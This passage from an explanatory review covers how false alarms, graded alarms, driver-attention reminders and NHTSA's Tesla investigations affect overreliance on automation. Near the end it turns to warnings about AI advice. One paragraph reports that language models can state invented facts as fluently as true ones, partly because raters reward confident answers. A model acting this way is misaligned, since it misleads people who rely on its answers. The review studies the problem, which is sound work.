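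A low PPV doesn't make a warning worthless. Suppose that a check costs 1, always reveals a failure and prevents the harm, while an uncaught failure costs 20. By the earlier rule, *p* × *L* > *c*, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a failure is above 5%. A warning with a PPV of 8% passes, although it is false eleven times in twelve. These are the costs over 10,000 uses:

| Policy | Checks | Uncaught failures | Total cost |
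|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Check every use | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check after each warning, 5% false alarms | 543 | 5 | 643 |
| Check after each warning, 0.5% false alarms | 95 | 5 | 195 |

Acting on the poor warning still reduces losses by about a third compared with never checking. It would be worse than never checking only if its false-alarm rate rose above about 8.6%.

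People can also act on a warning without checking it, for example by switching the aid off at once. If acting needlessly costs *F*, and acting on a true warning prevents the harm, then checking is the best choice when

*c*/*L* < PPV < 1 − *c*/*F*.

With *F* = 5, that means ignoring warnings with a PPV below 5%, checking those between 5% and 80%, and acting immediately on those above 80%.

### Do people ignore warnings that are usually false?

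When alarms are often false, people often ignore them or respond late. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect*. In most experiments on it, the alarm is itself the aid and reports a problem in the task, not a problem with another aid. In either case, the person faces much the same decision about whether to act on the warning.

Some people respond to about the same share of alarms as they believe are true, which psychologists call probability matching. This is a poor strategy. If 70% of alarms are true and there is no way to check them, someone who responds to all of them is right 70% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 70% is right only 58% of the time. In the example above, checking a random 8% of the warnings would lose 92% of what the warning could save.

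Other people follow all or nearly all alarms, or ignore all or nearly all of them. According to Schuler, just under 10% of participants in an early study by Bliss followed every alarm when 75% were true or ignored every alarm when 25% were true. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found that most participants, who ran a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task, followed or ignored at least 90% of alarms. Participants ignored that many only when half or fewer of the alarms were true. Ignoring an alarm that is usually false is the better choice if people can't check it and a needless response is as bad as a missed problem.

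In their second experiment, participants could check each alarm against further information, and they ignored far fewer alarms. This held even when checking took more effort, but people went back to ignoring alarms when the other task became more demanding. A heavier workload in effect raises *c*, so ignoring some of those alarms may also have been sensible. Günzler and Manzey report in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems* that people with access to raw data seem to tolerate a little uncertainty when following an alarm, but not when contradicting it.

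Schuler combined 22 studies in which people worked with an imperfect aid while doing another task. For every 10-point rise in PPV, the share of alarms that people followed without checking rose by about 7 points, and the share they checked fell by about 5, though the checking result comes from only three of the studies. The two shares are equal at a PPV of roughly 70%. Schuler takes this as a sign that people check appropriately, but the right point depends on the consequences of checking and not checking, which differed between studies. Still, it is encouraging that people respond to a less accurate alarm partly by checking more, and not just by ignoring it.

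Alarms in laboratory studies are also true far more often than warnings of rare failures. Even in air traffic control, Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that well over half the alarms from some conflict detectors may be false. If only 8% of warnings are true (a PPV of 8%), the chance that ten in a row are all false is about 42%. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, which used a simulated farm vehicle, found that people trusted an aid less when its errors were recent. People are therefore likely to have little trust in a warning system when a true warning arrives.

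### Do false alarms also make people distrust silence?

Joachim Meyer, who introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance on silence, argued that compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance on silence only on the NPV. If an alarm never misses a problem but often sounds for no reason, people should comply with it little but rely completely on its silence.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. Eight students had no aid, and eight had one that made no errors. Another eight had an aid that caught all 40 of these failures but also raised 32 false alarms. The last eight had an aid that caught only 8 failures but never raised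 a false alarm. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | *d′* for failures | Response time when the alarm was true | Tracking error before any alarm or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 131 |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 s | 98 |
| Many false alarms, no misses | 2.04 | 1.69 s | 243 |
| Many misses, no false alarms | 2.61 | 0.37 s | 182 |

(The text of the report gives the tracking errors for no aid and the perfect aid the other way round, which contradicts its conclusion that the perfect aid helped.)

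Misses affected only how much students relied on the aid's silence. Students whose aid often missed failures tracked the target less well, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge, but they responded to alarms as fast as students with a perfect aid. False alarms appeared to reduce both reliance on silence and responsiveness to alarms. Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to true ones, and they also tracked poorly while the alarm was silent, even though this aid never missed a failure.

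Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. That is true of detection in this task, but they raise another possible explanation for the poor tracking. The students may have looked at the gauge in advance so that they could judge an alarm faster when it came. This is quite plausible because the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. A student who glanced at the gauge early was preparing for an almost certain alarm, and might still have trusted the aid when it was silent. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because these students responded more slowly. But the students could have looked early and still needed to check again when the alarm sounded.

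*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) reports an earlier experiment with the same two kinds of error, which tracked pilots' eye movements. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' gaze towards the raw data and away from their other tasks. But eye movements can't distinguish distrust of the alarm's silence from preparation either.

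### What happens when the alarm makes both kinds of error?

Few aids make only one kind of error, and people might treat a signal that is never wrong as a special case. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, therefore used an aid that produced both false alarms and misses. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and decided whether a 3 was among them. Before each grid, the aid showed a red signal to indicate a 3 or a green signal to indicate no 3. The students couldn't look at a grid again, but they learned after every answer whether it was right.

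Half the students had red signals that were right 90% of the time and green signals that were right either 75% or 95% of the time. For the other half, the green signals stayed at 90% and the accuracy of the red ones varied. The researchers measured how much each signal changed a student's readiness to report a 3, compared with blocks that had no signals.

The accuracy of the red signals affected how students responded to green ones, but the accuracy of the green signals made no significant difference to how they responded to red ones. When only 75% of red signals were correct, students showed no reliance on the green signals, although 90% of those were correct. False alarms can't have had a larger effect simply because they were easier to notice, since both signals were equally visible and students got feedback every time. Students also gave the signals too little weight overall, and in every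 group they would have done better by copying the aid.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, showed 72 students similar grids for one second and added the option to look again for three seconds in exchange for 2 points. A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, so a second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points.

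One aid was right 80% of the time, whether it signaled "target" or "no target". A second was right for only 60% of its "target" signals, and a third for only 60% of its "no target" signals. The researchers told half the students that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The points were the same for both groups.

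Students re-checked more often when they thought they were screening for cancer, and the difference came mainly from those using the false-alarm-prone aid. With that aid and the cancer story, students often re-checked both kinds of signal, which Wiczorek and Meyer see as evidence that false alarms undermine trust in "no target" signals when the stakes seem high. With the same aid and the tissue story, students re-checked less than any other group. But each group had only about 12 students, and which signal they chose to re-check did not differ significantly between the aids. The evidence is clearer that students re-checked "no target" signals more often overall, even with the aid whose two signals were equally accurate, so they may have been more worried about missing a target than about reporting one that wasn't there.

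That worry could explain why people so readily stop relying on silence. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which lowering the PPV from 90% to 70% reduced unchecked compliance by about a quarter. A smaller drop in the NPV, from 98% to 93%, reduced unchecked reliance on silence by the same amount. People may still have been about equally sensitive to false alarms and misses, if they notice how often the aid is wrong rather than how often it is right. The share of alarms that were false tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of silences that were wrong rose by a similar factor of 3.5, from 2% to 7%.

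### Where do the results conflict?

A recent experiment fits Meyer's original distinction better. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor drones with an aid that warned of collisions. The researchers made the aid's misses and false alarms equally noticeable. Both kinds of error reduced trust by a similar amount, but people complied more with warnings from the miss-prone aid and relied more on the silence of the false-alarm-prone one.

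This may be consistent with Dixon and colleagues' findings. False alarms could weaken reliance on silence compared with a perfect aid, but weaken it less than misses do. In Dixon's experiment too, students agreed with 92% of correct silences from the false-alarm-prone aid, against 82% from the miss-prone one. Both experiments are compatible with misses greatly reducing trust in silence, and false alarms greatly reducing trust in alarms and, to a lesser extent, trust in silence.

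Wickens and Colcombe's results are harder to reconcile with Dixon's. Student pilots steered a simulated aircraft while watching a traffic display for other aircraft on a collision course. An alert for these conflicts was about 75% accurate. In one experiment, 12 pilots had an alert with 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft. In another, 12 different pilots had one with 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots with more false alarms did better at both tasks. Their sensitivity to conflicts (*d′*) was 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the other group, and their average steering error was about 11% lower.

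The alerts were almost equally good at distinguishing conflicts from safe passes, and Wickens and Colcombe admit that they can't fully explain the large gain. Each experiment used different pilots, so some of the gain may come from differences between the groups. The results probably also conflict with Dixon's because a larger share of the alerts were true, about 72% for the pilots compared with 56% for the students. Designers can therefore accept some extra false alarms to avoid misses, but Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming that the benefit would hold at a PPV well below 50%, where most warnings of rare failures would be.

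### Do graded alarms help?

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, indicates how likely a problem is instead of only whether there is one. In principle, this helps people decide which alarms to check. Suppose a designer splits the 543 warnings in the earlier example into two grades. The numbers here are invented:

| Grade | True | False | PPV | Worth checking if a check costs 1? | Worth checking if a check costs 5? |
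|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Failure likely" | 30 | 50 | 38% | Yes | Yes |
| "Failure possible" | 15 | 448 | 3% | No | No |
| Single warning, no grades | 45 | 498 | 8% | Yes | No |

If people check only the "likely" warnings, the total cost over 10,000 uses falls from 643 to 480, even though they miss 15 more failures. But a designer could get the same result by removing the "possible" warnings. Those warnings are useful only if people should sometimes check them, such as when an operator has nothing else to do and a check costs 0.5. Graded alarms should therefore help most when the cost of checking varies, because people can check only the "likely" warnings when they are busy.

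The evidence for this is thin and inconsistent. Schuler reports that Sorkin and colleagues compared a four-level alarm with an ordinary one in 1988 and found that the graded version helped only when people had to do a difficult tracking task at the same time. The reasoning above predicts this, but they tested only six students, although each did about 8,000 trials. In a later experiment with simulated radar, a graded alarm changed how readily people reported a submarine and where they looked, but didn't make them better at telling submarines from other objects.

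Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from adding a third alert level, which labeled near misses and narrow conflicts "traffic" instead of "conflict". In their first experiment, pilots steered slightly worse with the third level. They responded faster with it when steering was easy but slower when steering was hard, the reverse of what Sorkin's results suggest.

However, their graded alert gave pilots little more information than the ordinary two-level version. In the first experiment, 81% of its top-level alerts were true, compared with 78% of two-level alerts. In the second, the figures were 71% and 72%. The middle level was true about half the time, so it mostly indicated that a case was hard to judge. A graded alarm is useful only to the extent that its grades differ, and this one's top-level alerts were about as reliable as ordinary alerts. The experiments do not show whether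 more distinct grades would help.

Telling people an alarm's accuracy in advance is a simpler alternative. Schuler describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues with a combat aid that was always right when it identified a target as a friend, but whose "unknown" label could apply to a friend, an enemy or a neutral target. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the researchers told them its PPV. In Schuler's own experiments, people who had such information adjusted to the aid only slightly faster than those who learned from experience.

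### Why must a warning fail independently of the aid?

A second source of information helps most if it is right when the aid is wrong. Suppose an aid misses 10% of problems and a cue misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of problems. If the cue misses every problem that the aid misses, both miss 10%, and the cue has added nothing. In between, the share that both miss is

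0.02 + 0.12*ρ*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 raises the figure from 2% to 5.6%, nearly three times as many.

A cue's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it misses the same problems as the aid. A cue that misses 20% of problems, independently of the aid, is better protection than one that misses only 10% but always the same ones the aid misses. Errors can coincide because the aid and the cue use the same sensor, as the GPS and the radar map did on the *Royal Majesty*, or because some cases are hard to detect by any method. Fog, for example, makes a pedestrian difficult to detect for two cameras of different makes and for the driver.

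An alarm's value can also depend on how much of its information the person is already monitoring. In one experiment, people and an automated alarm watched a system for abnormal states while the people also did an easy or difficult tracking task. The person and the alarm monitored the same information, partly different information or entirely separate information. The more information they shared, the worse they were together at telling abnormal states from normal ones. The alarm's benefits didn't always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when much of the information was shared, which the experimenter thought was probably the usual situation outside the laboratory.

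Signal detection theory predicts that pattern. If a person and an alarm each have a *d′* of 1.5, combining their evidence in the best possible way gives

*d′* = 1.5 × √(2 / (1 + *r*)),

where *r* is the correlation between the random errors in what they observe. The result is 2.12 when the errors are independent, 1.73 when *r* = 0.5, and 1.5 when both see exactly the same thing. In that last case, a second opinion brings interruptions and nothing else, though an alarm can still be useful if the person would otherwise not be looking.

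### What if the warning almost never fails?

An accurate warning avoids the cry-wolf effect, but people may rely on it too much and stop monitoring the aid themselves. In an early account of cockpit automation, Wiener and Curry described how an alert meant to back up the crew's own monitoring can become the crew's main way of finding out about problems.

*Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) reviews several experiments, including one by Bailey and Scerbo in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand for three sessions of about 100 minutes each. Meanwhile, an alarm system that was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable handled failures on several displays. The more reliable the system was, the fewer of the failures it missed people caught and the longer they took to respond, and further practice didn't help.

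A less reliable warning would not necessarily be safer. If these figures are the share of failures that the system catches, the best system lets through only 0.3% of failures even if the person catches none. With the 87% system, the person would have to catch about 98% of the remaining failures to do as well. In Onnasch and colleagues' own experiment, 65 students monitored engine gauges with no alarm or with one that caught between 69% and 94% of failures. Every group with an alarm detected more failures, counting those caught by the alarm, than the group without one. The most reliable alarm gave the best result, while the least reliable one took more of the students' attention and hurt their performance on another task.

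The danger is greater when a warning stops working altogether. Suppose people without a warning catch 60% of an aid's failures. With a warning that flags 90% of failures, they look less often and catch only 10% of the rest, for a total of 91%. If somebody disconnects the warning without telling them, they catch only 10% of all failures. On average, they still catch more failures with the warning unless it is disconnected more than 38% of the time. But a disconnected warning is silent, just like a working one that has detected no failure, so nothing prompts people to start watching the aid again.

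## Do attention warnings stop drivers from over-relying on partly automated cars?

Attention warnings make drivers look at the road and touch the steering wheel, at least briefly. There is less evidence that they make drivers quicker to step in when the car fails, and it is still unclear whether they prevent crashes.

A partly automated car steers within its lane and keeps a set speed and distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver must keep watching the road and take over whenever the car meets something it can't handle, such as an object in its lane.

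No sensor can measure what a driver is thinking, so the car infers attention from behaviour. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, describe the usual methods. Some cars measure torque, the turning force that a hand puts on the steering wheel, or sense touch. Others use a camera to track the driver's eyes or head. If the car detects no sign of an attentive driver for long enough, it gives a reminder, which grows stronger until the driver responds. Tesla's Autopilot, with the software of 2021 and 2022, relied on torque and had four stages:

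| Stage | What the driver sees | Sound | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly, flashing blue light | None | Drives on |
| 2 | The icon turns red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | Drives on |
| 3 | The light flashes faster still | Two short tones | Drives on |
| 4 | Large red icon in the centre of the display | Continuous tone | Slows down and disables Autopilot for the rest of the drive |

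The first stage could last about 15 seconds, and the car sometimes skipped the middle ones.

These reminders are triggered cues, but they respond to the driver's behaviour rather than to a failure of the car. A driver can get the same reminder on an empty road and just before a collision. Like Skitka's "Verify" prompt, the reminder doesn't indicate when the automation is wrong. It can still help if a driver who looks up sees the danger and deals with it. There are therefore three separate outcomes to measure: attention (whether the driver is looking), readiness to act (whether the driver steers or brakes in time) and crashes.

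### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

An early test-track experiment showed that drivers can be attentive without being ready to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 drivers in three studies. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the 76 drivers from two of these studies in more detail.

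Each of the 76 drivers supervised the car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, which seemed to work almost perfectly. A test leader watched the driver on video and triggered a written reminder after long or repeated glances away from the road, then stronger reminders if the driver ignored it. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they let go for more than 5 seconds. The researchers had told all 76 that they might need to intervene, for example if there was an object in the lane.

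Then the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal either a garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a stationary car. The object was about 60 metres away, or 3 seconds at that speed. Drivers could also have glimpsed it from the top of a rise several seconds earlier. Their own car did not brake or warn them.

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it:

| Object | Hands on wheel required | Hands on wheel not required |
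|---|---|---|
| Balloon car | 5 of 15 crashed | 3 of 15 crashed |
| Garbage bag | 4 of 15 crashed | 9 of 31 crashed |

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. Even so, 30% of the drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 26% of the others. With groups this small, there could still be a real difference, but holding the wheel clearly didn't guarantee a timely response. Drivers hit the balloon car as often as the garbage bag, so even if some thought the bag was harmless enough to drive over, that can't explain much.

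Victor and colleagues explain the crashes as an expectation mismatch, in which drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act. About a third had no hand on the wheel at impact, about half never started to steer, and none braked. This problem differs from that of some of the Berlin students, who looked at a display without taking it in. A driver can recognise a stationary car and still wait for the automation to steer round it.

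The timing of the drivers' responses supports this explanation. Pipkorn and colleagues compared 46 drivers who reported high trust that the automation could handle the object with 26 who reported low trust. Both groups first showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but the low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group.

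Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that people judge when to act partly from how fast an object grows in their view. A driver who expects the car to brake will tolerate more of this growth before acting. Late noticing may also have contributed. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, though the difference was not significant after a correction for multiple tests.

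Drivers rated their trust after the event, which makes the ratings weaker evidence. Someone who has just hit a garbage bag has a reason to say they were counting on the car. All 76 drivers could also get reminders, so the comparison can't show how many more would have crashed without them. Still, a lot of overreliance can remain even when drivers are given both reminders and instructions.

Reminders worked better for a different kind of failure, in which the car silently drifted out of its lane. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands on the wheel. This made drivers more successful at intervening when the car drifted. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver holding the wheel may counter an abrupt steering error by reflex. With an object straight ahead, there is no steering error to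 counter, so the driver has to decide to act. Hands-on-wheel reminders may therefore prepare drivers better for steering errors but not for obstacles.

Reminders could also be used to test the driver. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a further analysis of the same drives, which found a greater risk of crashing among people who responded slowly to reminders, looked at the road too little, or kept their gaze unusually fixed on the centre of it. A car could respond to these signs before anything goes wrong, although none of these experiments tested whether that would prevent a crash.

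### Do drivers learn to satisfy the sensor?

A half-hour drive can't show how people respond to reminders over time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research group, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) therefore lent cars to volunteers for a month and filmed them driving.

Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove Tesla Model 3s for 12,161 miles on Autopilot. The drivers triggered 3,858 attention reminders, 98% of which ended at the first stage.

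| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Times the car disabled Autopilot | 9 | 1 |
| Share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

By the fourth week, drivers were getting a reminder about every three miles but rarely letting it escalate. In the period from 10 seconds before a first-stage reminder to 10 seconds after it, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Glances away from the road and activities unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Drivers took just as long as before to put a hand on the wheel after a reminder began, but let go about a second sooner once it stopped.

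Drivers also stopped reminders in several ways. Most turned the wheel slightly by hand, but in 3% of cases they used a knee or another body part, and in 14% they turned a small dial on the steering wheel, which the car accepted as a sign of attention. They had learned what input the sensor required and roughly how long they could wait before providing it.

The figures in the table imply that reminders with no hand on the wheel rose from roughly 50 per 1,000 miles to nearly 190. Some of the increase in their share may have come from drivers learning to avoid false alarms. Overall, about half of the first-stage reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to register, a problem Tesla drivers also complain of in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*. If drivers learned to hold the wheel in a way that prevented these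 false alarms, a larger share of the remaining reminders would come when their hands were off, even if they let go no more often than before. But this can't explain the whole change, because it would have reduced the total number of reminders, and the total rose.

The reminders took some attention away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder but only 56% during it, because they looked at the display instead. Many cars add sound or vibration at later stages for drivers who are looking elsewhere.

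Mueller and colleagues see some benefit in all this, since drivers replaced a few long lapses with many short ones. Whether that is safer depends on how quickly hazards develop. Suppose a hazard is visible for *T* seconds before impact, and a driver who looks up needs *r* seconds to avoid it. In a lapse of *ℓ* seconds, a hazard is dangerous if it appears during the first

*ℓ* − (*T* − *r*)

seconds, because the driver will then look up too late. If the result is negative, the lapse is harmless.

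For a driver who needs 3 seconds to respond to a hazard, two lapses of 15 seconds can be more dangerous than six of 5 seconds, though both total 30 seconds. If hazards are visible for 8 seconds, the long lapses contain 20 seconds in which a hazard could appear and the driver would look up too late to respond, while the short lapses contain none. If hazards are visible for only 3 seconds, as on the test track after the vehicle in front swerved, all 30 seconds are dangerous in both cases. The calculation assumes that a driver who looks up understands the scene immediately. However, IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) raises the possibility that lapses become so frequent that the moments of attention between them have little value.

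The month of filming can't show whether the reminders reduced over-reliance, because there was no group without reminders and the drivers were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. Mueller and colleagues analysed behaviour only around the reminders, so they can't say how attentive drivers were during the rest of each trip. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, in which the car disabled Autopilot, so the fall in lockouts mostly reflects that person's learning.

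Stronger reminders showed no clear benefit in a parallel study of Volvo's Pilot Assist. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 drivers in three groups. Two groups of 10 had reminders that asked them to steer. The third group of 9 drove after an update that added a picture of hands on a wheel, which turned from amber to red, and tones that became more insistent. In an earlier trial, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start.

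All three groups used phones, ate, groomed themselves or handled other things more often with Pilot Assist than without it. In the first two groups, this got worse over the month. The group with the stronger reminders was distracted from the beginning, for more than 30% of the time with Pilot Assist.

The new reminders shouldn't be blamed for that, because other things had changed too. Reagan and colleagues had recruited the last group differently, seeking people who drove a lot on highways, and their training had emphasised the benefits of the automation. An earlier update had also made the automated steering available on more stretches of road, which could encourage people to look away. Distraction might have been even worse without the stronger reminders, but they didn't prevent much of it.

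### Would it help to show drivers where the car might fail?

A car that displayed its uncertainty or its limits would give drivers a reason to be more careful at some moments than at others, which an attention reminder does not. Drivers do seem to respond to such reasons when they can recognise them. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify predictable failures of an automated car. Before these failures, drivers changed where they looked, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did with failures they couldn't foresee.

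This is evidence that the drivers were readier to take over, as well as more attentive. But all of them received the training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to it. Also, the cue was the road situation, which drivers had to interpret, rather than a display in the car. Earlier takeovers are not necessarily better, since a driver can take over early and steer badly.

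Victor's drivers also had training, and 60 of the 76 got it in a classroom, with examples of what the car couldn't handle. They then watched for half an hour as the car dealt with every situation it met. One likely reason the results differ is that knowing about a limit in general doesn't help much unless the driver can tell when it applies.

A display could supply that link when the car can detect that it is near its limit. On the test track, however, the car was meant to be unable to detect the object, so a display that accurately showed the car's own uncertainty estimate would have kept reporting low uncertainty as the car drove into the object. This might even have made things worse by giving drivers another reason to wait.

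Pipkorn and colleagues propose using the same swerve scenario to test a prompt given when the hazard appears. They expect drivers to respond earlier because the prompt would make them start judging how fast the object is approaching. That seems plausible, but a second sensor would have to trigger the prompt early enough to leave drivers time to steer.

### What have regulators found?

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated this question mostly through Tesla crashes. In 2022, it reviewed 16 collisions with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. Where there was video, the scene ahead would have been visible for 8 seconds on average. In the 11 collisions with enough data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, even though all of them had their hands on the wheel, according to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot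 as Feds Escalate Investigation*.

These collisions look much like the ones on the test track, in that the drivers had their hands on the wheel and didn't respond. But these drivers may have been looking elsewhere, and a review of crashes leaves out drivers who responded in time. Most of the cars gave a forward collision warning, which is triggered by the hazard rather than by the driver's behaviour. The warning came immediately before impact, so these crashes don't show how drivers would have responded to an earlier one.

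NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the document that closed the investigation, covers 956 reported crashes. NHTSA set aside about half of them, for example because data were missing or the other driver was at fault. It sorted the other 467 into three types:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The car hit something ahead that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
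| The car left the road after the driver had switched off automated steering by accident | 111 |

At least 13 of these crashes were fatal. NHTSA concluded that in some circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings did too little to keep drivers engaged, while its capabilities encouraged them to trust it. A better attention warning would mainly address the first type of crash. For slippery roads, a display of the car's limits might help more, since Tesla recommended against using Autopilot on them. Drivers who had cancelled the steering by accident needed to know that the car was no longer steering.

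The crash counts support NHTSA's judgement that the warnings were inadequate, but they don't show how many crashes the warnings prevented. Estimating that would require comparing crash rates per mile for similar driving with and without the warnings.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars to change their software. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the update made five changes. It enlarged the written reminder and moved it higher on the screen in two models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and made the attention requirements stricter near traffic lights and other controls off the highway. It suspended Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether the car had a cabin camera. It also let drivers choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever, so that accidental steering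 would switch off the whole system and the car would slow noticeably.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into this remedy in April 2024 after finding 20 crashes in cars with the new software, including 9 in which the car hit something in its path. When it tested the cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began. That is a poor result for drivers who block the camera, but it doesn't show what happens when the camera has a clear view. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy, the single-pull option, and could easily turn it off, even while driving.

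Twenty crashes in two million cars can't show whether the remedy worked, because some crashes would happen even with much better warnings. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the new software, and the number of hands-on-wheel warnings in each case. Together with crash reports, these figures could show whether crashes became rarer per mile. The best time to make that comparison was while many cars still had the old software. By January 2026, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) listed 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars as updated, which leaves few cars with the old software for comparison.

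None of these NHTSA documents gives crash rates from before and after the remedy. The agency has also opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving, a separate Tesla system. In March 2026, it expanded that investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles and moved it to the stage that usually comes before a possible recall, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

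## Do warnings reduce overreliance on advice from AI systems?

Warnings can make people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI system, but the effect varies between experiments, and some warnings also make people reject good advice. Warnings seem to work best in tasks where people can judge for themselves whether the advice is right.

Much of the recent research concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews why people overrely on these models. A model can present invented facts as fluently as true ones, and readers take a statement without a "maybe" as a confident claim. Training may make this worse, because the people who rate a model's answers often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are correct.

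Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several remedies, including disclaimers, expressions of doubt and added friction, which means anything that slows people down before they accept an answer. The remedies differ in how much information they give about the answer a person is looking at:

| Remedy | Example | Information about this answer |
|---|---|---|
| General warning before use | "20% of this system's advice is wrong" | None beyond the average |
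| Standing disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes" under every answer | None |
| Doubt marked on one answer | "I'm not sure, but...", or shading on a doubtful word | Some, if the model doubts its wrong answers more than its right ones |
| A step that makes people think first | The person answers before the advice appears | Some, from the person's own answer |

A general warning or a disclaimer, like an attention reminder in a car, can improve decisions only by getting people to use evidence they already have.

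### Can one sentence protect people from a biased AI?

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested general warnings in three experiments. Participants acted as clinicians looking for an invented disease in invented tissue samples that mixed dark and light cells. Some learned that mostly dark cells indicated the disease, and others learned that mostly light cells did. Everyone had to pass a practice test.

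Participants then classified 60 samples, each labeled "positive" or "negative" by a simulated AI. The AI mislabeled 10 of them, all with the same mixture, which was 40% dark cells in the first experiment and 60% in the other two. Finally, participants classified 25 more samples without the AI. Five of these had the same mixture as the mislabeled ones.

In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or neither statement. The true error rate was 16.7%. In the second, 198 people recruited online read that AI advice can help reduce human error, and about half also read that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third experiment repeated these two conditions and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI.

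The table compares errors on the samples the AI got wrong with errors on the mirror-image mixture, which the AI got right. Both mixtures were equally close to an even split. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | What people read | People | Errors where AI was wrong | Errors on mirror image, where AI was right | Errors on the first mixture once AI was off |
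|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of advice is wrong | 64 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of advice is correct | 52 | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 59 | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2 | AI can help, but can be wrong | 100 | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 2 | AI can help | 98 | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 3 | AI can help, but can be wrong | 81 | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | AI can help | 84 | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| 3 | The warning, but no AI | 78 | 4% | 13% | 6% |

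The first experiment gives weak support for Vicente and Matute's conclusion that designers should emphasise an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. Students who read "20% wrong" did better than those who read no figure, but only in the second half of the AI phase. They did not differ reliably from those who read "80% correct". Earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, also found no difference between the two wordings.

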